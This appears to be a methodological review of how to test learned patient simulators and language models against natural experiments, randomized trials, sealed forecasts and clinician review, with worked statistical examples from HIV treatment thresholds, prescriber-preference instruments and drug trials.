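HIV destroys CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, so a lower CD4 count generally means more advanced disease. Until August 2011, patients qualified for antiretroviral therapy, the standard drug treatment for HIV, under South African guidelines if they had fewer than 200 CD4 cells per microlitre of blood or an illness that defines AIDS. Other patients had to return for another test, usually about six months later.

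Bor, Moscoe and colleagues (2014), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs in Epidemiology*, followed patients in a rural district who had their first CD4 count between 2007 and 2011. They took deaths from a population survey that also covered people who had stopped attending the clinic. Patients just below 200 died at 0.65 times the rate of those just above it, even though a lower count is normally a bad sign. Bor and colleagues repeated the analysis with different ranges of CD4 counts:

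| First CD4 counts included | Patients | Hazard ratio for eligibility | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–350 | 4,391 | 0.59 | 0.42–0.83 |
| 50–350 | 3,710 | 0.65 | 0.45–0.94 |
| 100–300 | 2,557 | 0.66 | 0.42–1.04 |
| 150–250 | 1,293 | 0.68 | 0.35–1.32 |
| 175–225 | 623 | 0.54 | 0.21–1.41 |

A narrow range keeps the patients similar but includes fewer of them, while a wide range gives a more precise estimate but relies more on the assumption that the death rate follows a straight line on each side of the cutoff. Here the estimates are similar across ranges, which suggests that the choice of range did not create the result.

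Being just below the threshold raised the chance of starting treatment within three months by 36 percentage points and lowered the death rate by about 1.0 per 100 patients per year. Bor and colleagues divided the drop in the death rate by the rise in prompt treatment to estimate the effect on compliers. They estimated 2.9 fewer deaths per 100 compliers per year, with 4.0 under delayed treatment and 1.1 under prompt treatment.

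*Antiretroviral Therapy and Mortality in Rural South Africa* (Oldenburg, Seage and colleagues, 2018) used nearly the same patients to compare several methods. With no adjustment, treated patients died at 1.28 times the rate of untreated patients, so a life-saving drug appeared harmful. The threshold analysis gave a ratio of 0.59 for eligibility, and weighting by recorded characteristics gave 0.49 for treatment. Weighting worked because the records contained the main confounder, the CD4 count. The agreement supports both results because the two methods rely on different assumptions. The ratios need not match exactly, since weighting covers everyone in the study and the threshold analysis covers patients with CD4 counts near 200.

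The two teams' estimates differ more for the effect of treatment itself. Bor and colleagues estimated a hazard ratio of 0.28 among compliers, and Oldenburg and colleagues estimated 0.56 using a different statistical model. A tester should make the effect of eligibility the main comparison because both teams found similar values for it.

To pass a test on this threshold, a simulator would have to predict about 1.0 fewer deaths per 100 patients per year just below a count of 200 than just above it. The tester would run it on patients near the threshold under two strategies. Under the first, patients start treatment within three months. Under the second, they are retested every six months and start treatment once their count falls below 200 or they develop an AIDS-defining illness. Using no treatment at all as the comparison would exaggerate the benefit, because many patients above the threshold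 started later. The tester also needs to simulate the actual proportion of patients who started treatment on each side, since some above the threshold started anyway and some below it never did.

In August 2011, South Africa raised the CD4-count threshold for HIV treatment from 200 to 350, which gave researchers a chance to test predictions made before the policy took effect. *Effect of eliminating CD4-count thresholds on HIV treatment initiation in South Africa* found that patients with counts below 200 and above 350 started treatment at similar rates before and after the change. These two groups could therefore serve as controls for the newly eligible patients between 200 and 350.

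Bor, Fox and colleagues (2017), in *Treatment eligibility and retention in clinical HIV care*, studied 11,306 patients under the new rule and found no sign that anyone had manipulated the counts. The results near 350 were:

| | Just above 350 (not eligible) | Just below 350 (eligible) | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started treatment within six months | 17.8% | 43.2% | 25.4 |
| Still in care after a year | 31.8% | 49.7% | 17.9 |

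Dividing 17.9 by 25.4 gives an effect of 70 percentage points among compliers. Of those who started treatment because they were eligible, 91% were still in care a year later, compared with 21% of those who had to wait. This assumes that eligibility kept people in care only by getting them to start treatment. Counselling or extra screening for eligible patients would break that assumption.

A developer who had trained a simulator on earlier records could have registered predictions of these figures in July 2011. A simulator that assumed all eligible patients start treatment would have been badly wrong, because 57% of those just below the threshold did not start within six months. Survival would have been even harder to predict, because few earlier patients with counts between 200 and 350 had received prompt treatment.

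### Prescriber preference

Some clinicians use a drug more readily than others. If patients see whichever clinician is on duty, the clinician acts as an *instrumental variable*, meaning something that changes the treatment but has no other connection to the outcome. Suppose two clinicians divide the 2,000 patients evenly, with 500 severe and 500 mild patients each:

| | Clinician A | Clinician B |
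|---|---|---|
| Severe patients treated | 450 of 500 | 350 of 500 |
| Mild patients treated | 150 of 500 | 50 of 500 |
| Share treated | 60% | 40% |
| Deaths | 252 (25.2%) | 264 (26.4%) |

The effect is (25.2% − 26.4%) / (60% − 40%) = −6 percentage points. The shortage gave an estimate of −10 points for the same drug at the same hospital. Both estimates are correct because they apply to different groups of patients, and half the patients whose treatment depended on the clinician had mild disease.

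Small imbalances between the clinicians' patients can ruin this estimate. If 52% of clinician A's patients and 48% of clinician B's are severe cases, the same calculation gives 0.4 extra deaths per 100 treated patients instead of a benefit. The calculation divides by the difference in treatment rates, so a 1-point difference in death rates not caused by the treatment becomes a 5-point error in the estimated effect when treatment rates differ by 20 points, and a 20-point error when they differ by only 5.

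A clinician whose preference barely changes the treatment is a *weak instrument*. It magnifies errors and, in small samples, pulls the estimate towards the ordinary confounded comparison. Analysts measure an instrument's strength with an F-statistic from a model that predicts treatment, and a common rule of thumb is that it should be at least 10. A high value doesn't show that the clinicians have similar patients or that their other care is equally good. Both must be true for the instrument to measure an effect, though differences in practice at a held-out hospital can reveal a faulty simulator even when they aren't.

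*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) examined learned policies for choosing drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, using a registry from 20 South Korean hospitals. For 6,458 patients with an irregular heartbeat, Rhee used each hospital's rate of prescribing anticoagulants as an instrument. The instrument was strong, with an F-statistic of 515.6, but 10 of 28 checks found that patient characteristics varied with the prescribing rate. The estimated effect was 0.28 (95% interval −1.06 to 1.21), and Rhee concluded that the estimate had no causal meaning.

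Monotonicity is also doubtful for clinicians' prescribing preferences. One clinician may favour a drug in older patients and another in younger ones, so neither is more likely to prescribe it to every patient. The estimate then no longer applies to a clearly defined group of patients on whom to run the simulator.

### Staggered adoption of guidelines

Hospitals often adopt a new guideline in different years. For each adoption date, the tester can compare the change in outcomes at the adopting hospitals with the change at hospitals that have not yet adopted it, and then average the results.

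Hospitals that adopted a guideline earlier can make poor controls, because their results may still be changing. Suppose a guideline lowers a hospital's death rate by 2 percentage points in its first year of use and by another 2 in its second, as staff gain experience. One hospital adopts it in year 1 and another in year 2. During year 2, the death rate falls by 2 points at both, so comparing them suggests that the guideline did nothing at the second hospital. A common regression method, which adjusts for each hospital and each year, can include such comparisons without showing them.

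The method also assumes that hospitals would have followed parallel trends without the guideline. This may be false if hospitals adopt the guideline because their results are getting worse, or if they hire specialists at the same time. Rhee studied the spread of treatment with two antiplatelet drugs among 39,947 patients at 10 hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Trends differed before adoption, so Rhee excluded the analysis from the study's main evidence.

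The number of hospitals limits precision more than the number of patients does. Rhee also studied newer anticoagulants in 13,387 patients at 15 hospitals. A standard regression for good recovery gave a p-value of 0.021, which would usually count as evidence of an effect, but two methods designed for small numbers of hospitals gave 0.110 and 0.757. A tester who reported only the standard regression could reject a correct simulator or accept a faulty one because of chance differences between a few hospitals.

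### Learned models tested in this way

Few studies published in 2025 and 2026 tested learned patient simulators against natural experiments. Rhee's study came closest, but it only used natural experiments to estimate drug effects and did not compare a simulator's predictions with those estimates. It used two designs, and neither passed its checks.

Developers have relied on evidence other than natural experiments. *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* compared its simulations with known clinical patterns, such as higher mortality at older ages. *ICare-DT* (2026) reports that researchers had tested its intensive-care simulator's treatment predictions only on a benchmark of partly artificial records. On that benchmark, an earlier version estimated average effects with an error of 0.021. Predicting no effect for every treatment gave a lower error, 0.017, because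 the true average effect was zero in 71% of the cases. The benchmark therefore could not show that the simulator had learned what treatments do.

In an earlier study, *Training and Evaluating Causal Forecasting Models for Time-Series*, Crasson, Nabet and Lécuyer (2024) came closer to a direct test. They scored learned models against effects estimated with a form of regression discontinuity, using the moment when a treatment changed as the threshold. They fitted one line to the outcomes before that moment and another to the outcomes after it, and took the gap between the lines as the effect.

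The first test used train tickets, with price as the treatment and sales as the outcome. The model with the smallest forecasting error had the largest error in predicted effects, 0.216 compared with 0.120 for the best model. It predicted that raising the price would increase sales on 13% of trains, because operators charge more when they expect high demand.

Crasson and colleagues then used intensive-care records from MIMIC-III to test predictions of how ventilation and vasopressors change blood pressure. Again, the model that best forecast the next hour did not have the smallest error in predicted effects, but its error was only slightly larger, at 2.89 compared with 2.86. Retraining the same model from a different random start changed its score by more than that.

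The medical test also has a more basic weakness: clinicians change a treatment because the patient's condition is changing, so the timing of the change is not independent of the outcome. If a clinician starts a vasopressor just as a patient's blood pressure drops sharply, the gap between the lines includes the drop, and the drug can appear to lower blood pressure. A simulator that learned the same mistake from the records would then score well.

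## Comparing simulated treatment arms with randomized trials

A randomized trial assigns treatment by chance, so its estimate avoids the main weakness of matched cohorts and usually needs fewer assumptions than a natural experiment. A tester can simulate the same trial and check whether the two results agree.

Few developers have compared simulated treatment arms with randomized trials. Alicem Koyun screened 447 medical papers from workshops at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* Only 26 modelled a patient's course or a trial arm, and no abstract described both a representation of the treatment and a check against a real trial arm. Tests of medical language models have a similar gap. Kaul and Khurshid (*Position*, 2026) examined a review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of such models and found only 180 reusable tests focused on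 treatment.

### Running a trial inside a simulator

1. Obtain the baseline records of the trial's participants, if the investigators will share them. Otherwise, select patients from other records who meet the eligibility criteria, and weight them to match the characteristics the trial reported.
2. Start at randomization and run every patient under both strategies, including the trial's rules for doses, other drugs and stopping.
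3. If the trial reports the effect of being assigned to a treatment, reproduce the proportion of patients in each arm who actually received it.
4. Count the outcome as the trial did, over the same follow-up.
5. Subtract the simulated risk in the control arm from the simulated risk in the treated arm, and compare the result with the trial's difference.

The tester has to simulate both arms. Suppose that in a trial, as in the 2,000-patient example, 24% of patients die with the drug and 30% die without it. A simulator that overstates every risk by 5 percentage points predicts 29% and 35%, so its difference of 6 points is still correct. A tester who compared the simulated 29% with the trial's real 30% would conclude that the drug prevents only 1 death per 100 patients.

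Matching the published averages may not be enough to reproduce the trial's patients. Suppose half the participants have severe disease, half have kidney failure, and the drug prevents 20 deaths per 100 patients who have both but does nothing for anyone else. If the two conditions occur independently, a quarter of participants have both, and the drug prevents 5 deaths per 100 participants overall. If the conditions always occur together, half have both, and it prevents 10. The trial's published table of baseline characteristics would look the same in either case.

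### Why landing inside the confidence interval proves little

Developers often count a prediction as correct if it falls within the trial's 95% confidence interval. In a trial with 500 patients per arm and death rates of 24% with treatment and 30% in the control arm, the interval for the difference runs from about −11.5 to −0.5 percentage points. Predicted falls of 3 and 10 points would both pass, although the first is half the trial's estimate and the second is two-thirds larger than it.

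The standard also becomes easier to meet as the trial gets smaller. The table assumes the same death rates in trials of three sizes.

| Patients per arm | 95% interval, points | Predicts −3 | Predicts −10 | Predicts +10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −23.4 to 11.4 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 500 | −11.5 to −0.5 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 5,000 | −7.7 to −4.3 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

In the smallest trial, a simulator passes even if it predicts 10 extra deaths per 100 patients. In the largest, a prediction of 8 fewer deaths per 100 would fail, although it is only 2 points from the estimate. A developer could therefore raise the pass rate by choosing small trials.

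Setting a margin of acceptable error in advance avoids this problem, because a simulator passes only if the whole range of plausible errors fits inside the margin. With a 2-point margin, the trial would need about 3,800 patients per arm for a simulator to pass, even if its prediction matched the trial's estimate exactly. Far fewer patients are needed to reject a badly wrong simulator. For example, the simulator trained without severity predicts 15.6 extra deaths per 100, which is outside the interval even with 50 patients per arm.

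Comparing a simulator with many trials is more informative than comparing it with one. If a simulator predicted every true effect exactly, its predictions would fall inside about 95% of the trials' 95% confidence intervals, so a much lower proportion indicates a problem with the simulator or the comparison.

### HealthFormer's 41 comparisons

*Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues, 2026) compares HealthFormer's simulations with published trial results. HealthFormer is a neural network trained on data from a study of about 15,000 people. It processes each person's blood tests, body measurements, sleep recordings and medicines as a sequence and predicts later measurements. To simulate a drug, the researchers add entries for that drug to the sequence.

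The team collected 41 published results for drugs and exercise. For each one, they generated 200 artificial patients, drawing each characteristic from a bell curve with the published average and spread, and predicted the outcome with and without the treatment. The predicted direction of the effect was right in all 41 comparisons, and the predicted size was inside the published 95% interval in 30. An exactly correct simulator would land inside about 39 on average.

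The prediction for amlodipine was close to the published result, but some of the misses were large:

| Treatment and measurement | Simulated change | Published change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine, systolic blood pressure | 7.9% | 7.5% (6.5–8.5) |
| Ramipril, systolic blood pressure | 10.1% | 2.4% (1.5–3.3) |
| Empagliflozin, systolic blood pressure | 9.8% | 3.1% (2.0–4.5) |
| Rosuvastatin, LDL cholesterol | 24.7% | 46% (43–49) |
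| Atorvastatin, LDL cholesterol | 25.1% | 37% (35.5–38.5) |
| High-dose semaglutide, body weight | 8.3% | 14.9% (13.8–16.0) |

The interval standard also produced odd results. For empagliflozin combined with losartan, the simulated effect of 15.0% counted as a match for the published 10.8% because the interval reached 15.1%. For losartan alone, the simulated effect was also 15.0%, which was closer to the published 17.4% but counted as a miss because the interval was narrow. Two other matches were for combined treatments that no trial had tested, and their published "effects" were estimates made by adding up separate effects.

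Lutsker and colleagues calculated the size of each simulated effect as:

effect (%) = 100 × |average with treatment − average without it| / average without it

The vertical bars remove the sign, so an 8% rise in blood pressure and an 8% fall both become 8%. Used alone, this measure would not show whether a simulated drug had the opposite effect to the real one. The team checked direction separately by comparing the signs of the simulated and published effects, so such an error should have lowered the count of 41. But they report most effects without a sign, so readers cannot confirm the count from the published figures.

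Getting the direction right was also easy. Most of the comparisons pair an established treatment with a measurement it is known to improve, so always predicting improvement would do about as well. Statins slightly raise HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, so predicting that effect would have been a harder test. The paper lists this comparison in its methods section but not among its 41 results. In a separate check, the paper counts it as a success that simulated statins leave HbA1c unchanged.

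Comparing simulated drugs only with no treatment can also hide errors that matter to a clinician choosing between two statins. In STELLAR, the trial that supplied the figures for both rosuvastatin and atorvastatin, rosuvastatin lowered LDL cholesterol by 9 percentage points more. The simulated effects of the two drugs were almost identical, but both drugs still counted as correct because each effect was in the right direction compared with no treatment.

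In addition, the published figures measure change from the start of the trial, while the simulated figures measure the difference from an untreated group. If people lose 15% of their weight on a drug and 2% on placebo, the change from the start is 15%, but the drug's effect is 13 percentage points.

Lutsker and colleagues say that their results do not demonstrate causal effects. They attribute the underestimates mainly to the training data, in which large changes were rare and statin entries did not distinguish high-intensity from moderate treatment. They suggest that drugs such as empagliflozin appeared too effective at lowering blood pressure because the records did not separate the drugs' effects from other improvements that happened at the same time.

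The team also tested HealthFormer on 200 participants in a trial of personalized diets. Across the six measurements with enough data, the average correlation between predicted and actual six-month changes was 0.64 when the model's input included glucose readings, diet logs and clinical measurements from those six months. With only the baseline measurements, the correlation was 0.39. Both results are tests of factual prediction and do not show what the diet changed.

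### Hiding the drug from the model

A model can predict trial results fairly well just from what is typical for the disease, such as the usual size of the placebo response. Koyun therefore measured how much a model's accuracy depends on having the tested treatment in its input.

Koyun started with 30,119 completed trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, an American registry where investigators post results, and extracted 9,996 contrasts from 7,207 of them. Each contrast is the result in a treated arm minus the result in a comparison arm, on the trial's first main outcome. Models could train on results posted before 2023, and the main test used 878 contrasts from 655 later trials with yes-or-no outcomes.

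For each model, Koyun made an *intervention-blind* copy. This copy receives the disease, outcome, eligibility criteria, trial design and type of comparison, but none of the fields that name or describe the treatment. A model that needs training is trained again without those fields, and a language model gets the same prompt with the fields removed. The score is:

interventional skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the full model / mean squared error of the blind copy)

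A score of 0 means that knowing the treatment made no difference, and a negative score means that it made the predictions worse. Trial results contain chance error, so even a perfect model could not reach 1. The highest possible score was about 0.87 for the registry-trained model and 0.82 for the largest language model.

The registry-trained model combined many small decision trees. The three language models received only the trial's registered protocol as input. In the table, "error removed" is the reduction in error compared with predicting the average effect for every trial.

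| Model | Error removed, treatment hidden | Error removed, treatment shown | Interventional skill (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry-trained model | 30% | 21% | −0.12 (−0.21 to −0.05) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 57% | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 35% | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 40% | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.15) |

The registry-trained model did better when the treatment was hidden from it, even though all of these models would seem able to predict treatment effects in an ordinary test. Koyun attributes most of the negative score to the way the model combined the text about the outcome with the text about the treatment. Other designs scored between −0.05 and 0, so it is reasonable to conclude that the model had no interventional skill. It did no better on drugs that had appeared in its training data. Adjusting the blind copy's predictions using earlier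 trials of the same drug did not help either, with a score of −0.04.

Claude Sonnet 5 predicted more accurately when it knew the treatment, but four-fifths of its apparent accuracy remained when the treatment was hidden. A score of 0.20 means a 20% reduction in squared error, but only about an 11% reduction in the typical size of an error.

Data quality affected the score considerably. In a check of 100 contrasts from the first version of the data, only 76 paired the arms correctly. Some of the others compared two doses of the same drug. After Koyun corrected the rules, 96 of 100 were valid, and Claude Sonnet 5's score on an earlier version of the prompt fell from 0.39 to 0.27.

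### Swapping the arms and substituting the drug

Two further tests examined how Claude Sonnet 5 used the treatment information. Both used the earlier prompt, which included arm descriptions from the posted results.

The first test swapped the treated and comparison arms. If a drug lowers a risk by 6 points relative to placebo, placebo raises it by 6 points relative to the drug, so the sign of the prediction should reverse. The sign reversed in 86% of the 742 contrasts where the original prediction was not close to zero. With the registry-trained model, it reversed in only 7%, because that model's method is largely insensitive to word order.

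In the second test, Koyun replaced the real treatment with a drug that should have no effect on the disease. This was loratadine, an allergy drug, in trials of heart and metabolic disease, and ezetimibe, which lowers cholesterol, in all others. The predictions became much less accurate than when the treatment was hidden, as expected if the model uses the drug's identity. In placebo-controlled trials, the average size of the predicted effect fell from 18.6 to 11.3 percentage points.

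A drug that does nothing should produce a predicted effect close to zero. One of several criteria Koyun registered in advance required the new predictions to be less than half the size of the originals, but they were 0.59 times the size, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.69. The model evidently predicts that any tested treatment will work to some extent.

Both tests are easy to run on a patient simulator and require no trial results. A tester can swap the treatment orders between the arms, or replace the drug with one that cannot affect the outcome, and then check whether the predictions respond correctly.

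### Clues in the blind copy and memorized results

Other clues can identify a drug even after its name is removed. If a trial of ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, admits only patients who have never taken a biologic drug, the trial is probably testing a biologic. Given the blind version of the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 guessed the right class of drug for 45% of contrasts and the exact drug for 21%, compared with 2% and 1% expected by chance.

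The blind copy therefore already has some information about the treatment, so the skill score understates how much that information contributes, which is why Koyun calls the score a lower bound. Koyun also describes positive skill as necessary for interventional validity. This is too strong, because a simulator could predict every effect correctly and still score 0 if the drug could be fully identified from the rest of the protocol.

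Memorization can push the score in the other direction. A language model's training data may include a trial's results, and the drug's name could help the model reproduce them. This is a realistic concern because Kaul and Khurshid found that large medical language models learn from publications and trial reports.

To test for memorization, Koyun used Llama 3.1 70B, whose training data ended in December 2023. For 217 contrasts, the trial finished and its results first appeared after that date. The model's skill on these was 0.01 (95% interval −0.10 to 0.12), compared with 0.10 on the older trials. Memorization would produce this pattern, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With the earlier prompt, skill was 0.09 in both groups, but some of that prompt's descriptions of the arms contained words such as "responded" that hint at the result.

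Claude Sonnet 5's training data ran to January 2026, so no trial in the test was certain to be absent from that data. The model scored 0.20, the highest of the four models in the table, but it is unknown how much of that score came from memorized published results.

Koyun lists other limits. Investigators post results for only a minority of the trials due to report, so the sample is selective. The data describe each trial's patients only by averages. A positive score could come from something that merely accompanies the treatment, and it is not evidence about individual patients. The models were also overconfident, and Claude Sonnet 5's 90% intervals contained the real result only 70% of the time.

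None of the models in the study simulates individual patients, and the test needs to be modified for one that does. If a simulator starts both arms from the same records and the treatment is hidden, the arms are identical, so the blind copy always predicts no effect. Almost any simulator that predicts that drugs work would beat it. A fairer blind copy would be told that the treated arm receives *some* drug for the disease, but not which one.

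### Applying a trial's result to different patients

Developers also use simulators to predict what a trial would have found in other patients. *A novel digital twin strategy* (2026) presents RCT-Twin-GAN, a model trained on one trial's data to generate artificial participants who resemble those of a second trial. Its developers tested it on SPRINT and ACCORD, two trials of intensive blood pressure treatment. The treatment clearly reduced cardiovascular events in SPRINT but not in ACCORD.

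| Source of the treatment effect | Hazard ratio in the original trial | Hazard ratio with the other trial's kind of patients |
|---|---|---|
| SPRINT | 0.75 (0.64–0.89) | 0.79 (0.72–0.86) |
| ACCORD | 0.88 (0.73–1.06) | 0.87 (0.68–1.13) |

The developers report that the artificial trials reproduced the originals, but each one matched the trial that supplied its training data, even though its patients now resembled those of the other trial. If differences between the patients explained the different results, giving SPRINT patients like ACCORD's should have moved its ratio from 0.75 most of the way to ACCORD's 0.88, but it moved only to 0.79.

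There are several possible explanations. The trials may have differed in ways other than their patients, or the model may respond too little to patients' characteristics. Everyone in ACCORD's blood pressure trial had diabetes, and SPRINT excluded people with it, so a model cannot learn from SPRINT data how diabetes changes the effect. The difference between the original ratios may also be due to chance, because it is only about 1.3 standard errors. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations, so it is weak evidence that the model can predict effects in new populations.

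The interval for the artificial version of SPRINT is also about half as wide as the original trial's. The generated patients add no new information about the treatment, so the narrower interval should not make anyone more confident in the result.

### Predicting the control arm

Many commercial "digital twins" predict only what would happen to a trial's participants without the new treatment. This is much easier than predicting the treatment's effect, because past records contain many patients who received usual care. A simulator can do it very well without any information about the new drug.

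One use of these predictions keeps the real control group. In *prognostic covariate adjustment*, or PROCOVA, a model trained on earlier patients predicts each participant's outcome under the control treatment. The analyst then includes that prediction in the trial's regression:

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if treated, 0 if not) + β₂ × predicted outcome + chance error

The treatment effect is β₁. The prediction accounts for some of the variation between patients, which makes the estimate of β₁ more precise. In a trial of the patients from the 2,000-patient example, adjusting for a correct prediction based on severity would give the same precision with about a sixth fewer participants.

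If the prediction is poor, the trial loses this gain, but the estimate is not biased, because chance still decides who gets the drug. A model that overstated everyone's risk by 10 points would give the same β₁, since β₀ would absorb the error. Koyun notes that the European Medicines Agency issued a qualification opinion on PROCOVA in 2022. That opinion supports a way of analysing trials that have real controls, but it isn't evidence that the underlying model can predict what a drug does.

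A *simulated control arm* replaces some or all of the real controls with predictions. This can be attractive when a disease is too rare for investigators to recruit two full groups, or when patients won't risk receiving a placebo. Every participant can get the new treatment, and the trial may finish sooner and cost less. A carefully checked simulation may well be an improvement when the only realistic alternative is a trial with no comparison group.

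The main objection to a simulated control arm is that any error in its predicted risk becomes an equal error in the estimated effect. Suppose 1,000 patients take the drug and 24% die. Without the drug 30% would have died, but the simulator predicts 34%. The drug then appears to prevent 10 deaths per 100 patients instead of 6. A simulator can generate unlimited controls, so the only chance error left is in the treated group, and the 95% interval for the change in mortality runs from −12.6 to −7.4 percentage points, which excludes the true effect of −6. An ordinary trial with 500 patients in each arm has a wider interval, but on average that interval is centred on the true effect.

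Such an error can occur even with a good model. Usual care may have improved since the training records were made, trial participants may be healthier than ordinary patients with the same records, or the trial may measure outcomes more carefully. Koyun reports that published guidance on outside control groups consistently calls for checks against patients who received the control treatment at the same time.

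Those checks require many of the control patients that the simulation was meant to replace. If the investigators randomize 200 patients to the control treatment, the difference between their death rate and the predicted one has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the check would often miss the 4-point error above. Reducing the margin to 4 points takes about 500 controls, as many as in the ordinary trial. The case for simulated controls is therefore strongest when the expected benefit is much larger than any plausible error in the predicted risk, and weakest for drugs with modest effects.

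### Forecasts sealed before the results

A *sealed forecast* rules out memorized results, because the developer records a prediction for a trial that is still running and cannot change it later. For the forecast to count as evidence, the developer should:

1. Choose the trials by a stated rule, such as every phase 3 trial of sepsis treatment due to report next year.
2. Freeze the simulator and predict the difference between the arms for each trial, with an interval.
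3. Deposit the predictions with an independent body, or publish a digital fingerprint of the file that would reveal any change, before investigators learn who received which treatment.
4. Publish every forecast when the results arrive, including the wrong ones.

The rule for choosing trials and the promise to publish all results prevent selective reporting. If 100 developers each predicted the winners of five trials by tossing a coin, about three would get all five right and could present that record as evidence that their simulations work.

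Forecasts also have to beat a simple guess. Koyun cites research showing that new treatments beat established ones only about half the time. Tossing a coin would correctly pick the winner in at least 8 of 10 such trials 5.5% of the time. Forecasts must be more accurate to beat a guess where success is common. If 70% of trials of a given kind succeed, someone who predicts success every time has a 15% chance of getting at least 9 of 10 right.

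The Brier score penalizes overconfidence in forecasts that give probabilities, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who always gives the new treatment a 50% chance of being better scores 0.25. One who names a winner with 80% confidence scores 0.16 if right 80% of the time, but 0.28 if right only 60% of the time, which is worse than always saying 50%.

Predicting which trials succeed is still a weak test of a simulator. Success depends on the number of participants and the choice of outcome as well as on the drug, so a simulator could correctly predict whether a trial succeeds and still be far off on the size of the effect. The forecast should therefore state the expected difference in percentage points, and the tester should compare its error with that of a forecast from an intervention-blind copy, sealed at the same time. The five trials of vasopressor timing now in progress would suit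 this test, although each would need several thousand patients per arm to show that a simulator is accurate to within 2 points.

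## What clinicians can and cannot judge

Every test described so far compares a simulator's predictions with what happened to real patients. Developers often ask clinicians to review simulated patients instead, which is quicker and needs no trial. What the review shows depends on the question developers ask the clinicians.

| Question | What the reviewer reads | What the answer can reveal |
|---|---|---|
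| Is the simulated course medically possible? | The simulated record | Impossible values, or events in an impossible order |
| Could this patient have received the proposed treatment? | The real record up to time zero | Reasons the treatment was never an option |
| Why did the clinician choose the real treatment? | Notes written before the decision | Confounders missing from the coded data |
| Did an adverse event happen, and did the treatment cause it? | The real record after treatment | Miscoded events, and some events the treatment can't have caused |

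### What reviewers can find

Reviewers judging whether simulated courses are possible should see average responses as well as single patients. A clinician who read a single TWICE course in which high potassium fell to normal after potassium chloride might think the first reading was false, but would know that such a fall was wrong if it appeared in the average across patients.

Reviewers can also correct the positivity count. In the 2,000-patient example, 200 severe patients went without the drug. If their charts show that 150 of them had a condition that ruled out the drug, only 50 untreated patients had both options. Treatment bundles need a similar check, because the ventilator settings that Wang and colleagues copied from one patient to another were real but may not suit the patient who receives them in the simulation.

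Chart review can reveal reasons for treatment that are missing from the coded data. Suppose those data omit disease severity but clinicians' notes describe it. Reviewers read the notes of 100 treated and 100 untreated patients and find severe disease in 80 of the treated patients and 20 of the untreated ones. The tester now knows that an important confounder is missing and can extract it from everyone's notes. Reviewers should read only notes written before the treatment decision and should not know the outcome, because someone who knows that a patient died may judge the patient sicker from the same notes.

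This method misses reasons that nobody wrote down, but asking clinicians to record their reasons when they decide would capture some of them.

Reviewers can confirm that an adverse event happened, but they usually can't tell whether the drug caused it, because nobody knows which patients would have had the event without the drug. Suppose 2 in every 100 patients would have a major bleed anyway, and the drug causes 3 more. Reviewers can confirm that 5 of every 100 treated patients bled, but they usually can't identify the 3 whose bleeds the drug caused. They can rule out the drug as the cause of a bleed that began before the first dose.

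### Why a wrong simulator can produce plausible patients

The simulator trained without severity reproduces the recorded death rates, and each simulated death or survival can look just like a real one. A reviewer who compares simulated patient courses with real ones will therefore find nothing wrong. The error appears only when a user switches a patient's treatment, and no chart shows what would have happened to that patient under the other treatment.

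A clinician might still object that this drug should not raise the death rate by 15.6 percentage points. That objection is a forecast of the drug's effect, based on knowledge from outside the chart, so its value depends on how well experts predict such effects.

### How well experts forecast treatment effects

Atanasov, Diamantaras and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response*, asked 71 neurology experts to forecast the results of three large trials that were about to finish. They measured accuracy with a form of the Brier score, where lower is better, and compared the experts' averaged forecasts with a noncommittal forecast.

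| Trial | Experts' averaged forecast | Noncommittal forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0.340 | 0.185 |
| Multiple sclerosis | 0.107 | 0.098 |
| Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis | 0.090 | 0.090 |

Only 18% of the experts did better than the noncommittal forecast. Their 95% intervals contained the actual result 44% of the time.

Investigators are also too optimistic about their own trials. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022) compared trial leaders' forecasts with the results of 104 trials. On average, the leaders gave their trials a 59.6% chance of success, but 43.3% succeeded. Their Brier score of 0.25 was no better than always forecasting 50%, although they were somewhat able to rank trials by their chance of success (AUROC 0.76).

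Laboratory research shows a similar pattern. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017) asked researchers to predict the results of attempts to repeat published mouse experiments. The researchers expected a 75% chance that each repeat would reach statistical significance, but none of the five repeats with results did. Researchers with more expertise in the specific topic were less accurate.

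The best result for experts comes from *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results* (Doussau, Kane and colleagues, 2023). Across 1,217 forecasts for 25 trials, 148 cancer specialists had Brier scores of 0.21 to 0.22, significantly better than always saying 50%, and an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.73. They predicted whether each trial would succeed but did not predict the size of the effect.

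Trial results are hard to forecast, because investigators usually run trials when experts are unsure of the answer. Forecasting them poorly doesn't mean that clinicians are wrong about whether insulin lowers potassium. Clinicians are therefore a good check on a simulator where the pharmacology is well established, but a poor reference for open questions, such as when to start vasopressors. A simulator would be most useful for these open questions.

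### Designing the review

1. Draw one random sample of cases, and another from cases where the simulator recommends a different treatment from the one the clinician gave.
2. Mix in real courses, presented in the same format.
3. Hide which courses are real, and hide the simulator's advice.
4. Have at least two clinicians rate each case alone, using written definitions.
5. Settle disputes by a rule fixed in advance, but keep the original ratings.
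6. Report how often the reviewers agreed before any discussion, and give separate results for real and simulated courses.

Cases where the simulator and clinicians disagree need extra attention because the simulator's advice would change care. But oversampling these cases distorts the overall result unless each group is weighted by its size. Suppose the simulator disagrees with clinicians about 200 of 2,000 patients, and its simulated courses are implausible for 40% of these patients and 5% of the others. If reviewers examine 100 cases from each group, they would find about 45 implausible courses among 200, or 22.5%. Weighting by group size gives 8.5%.

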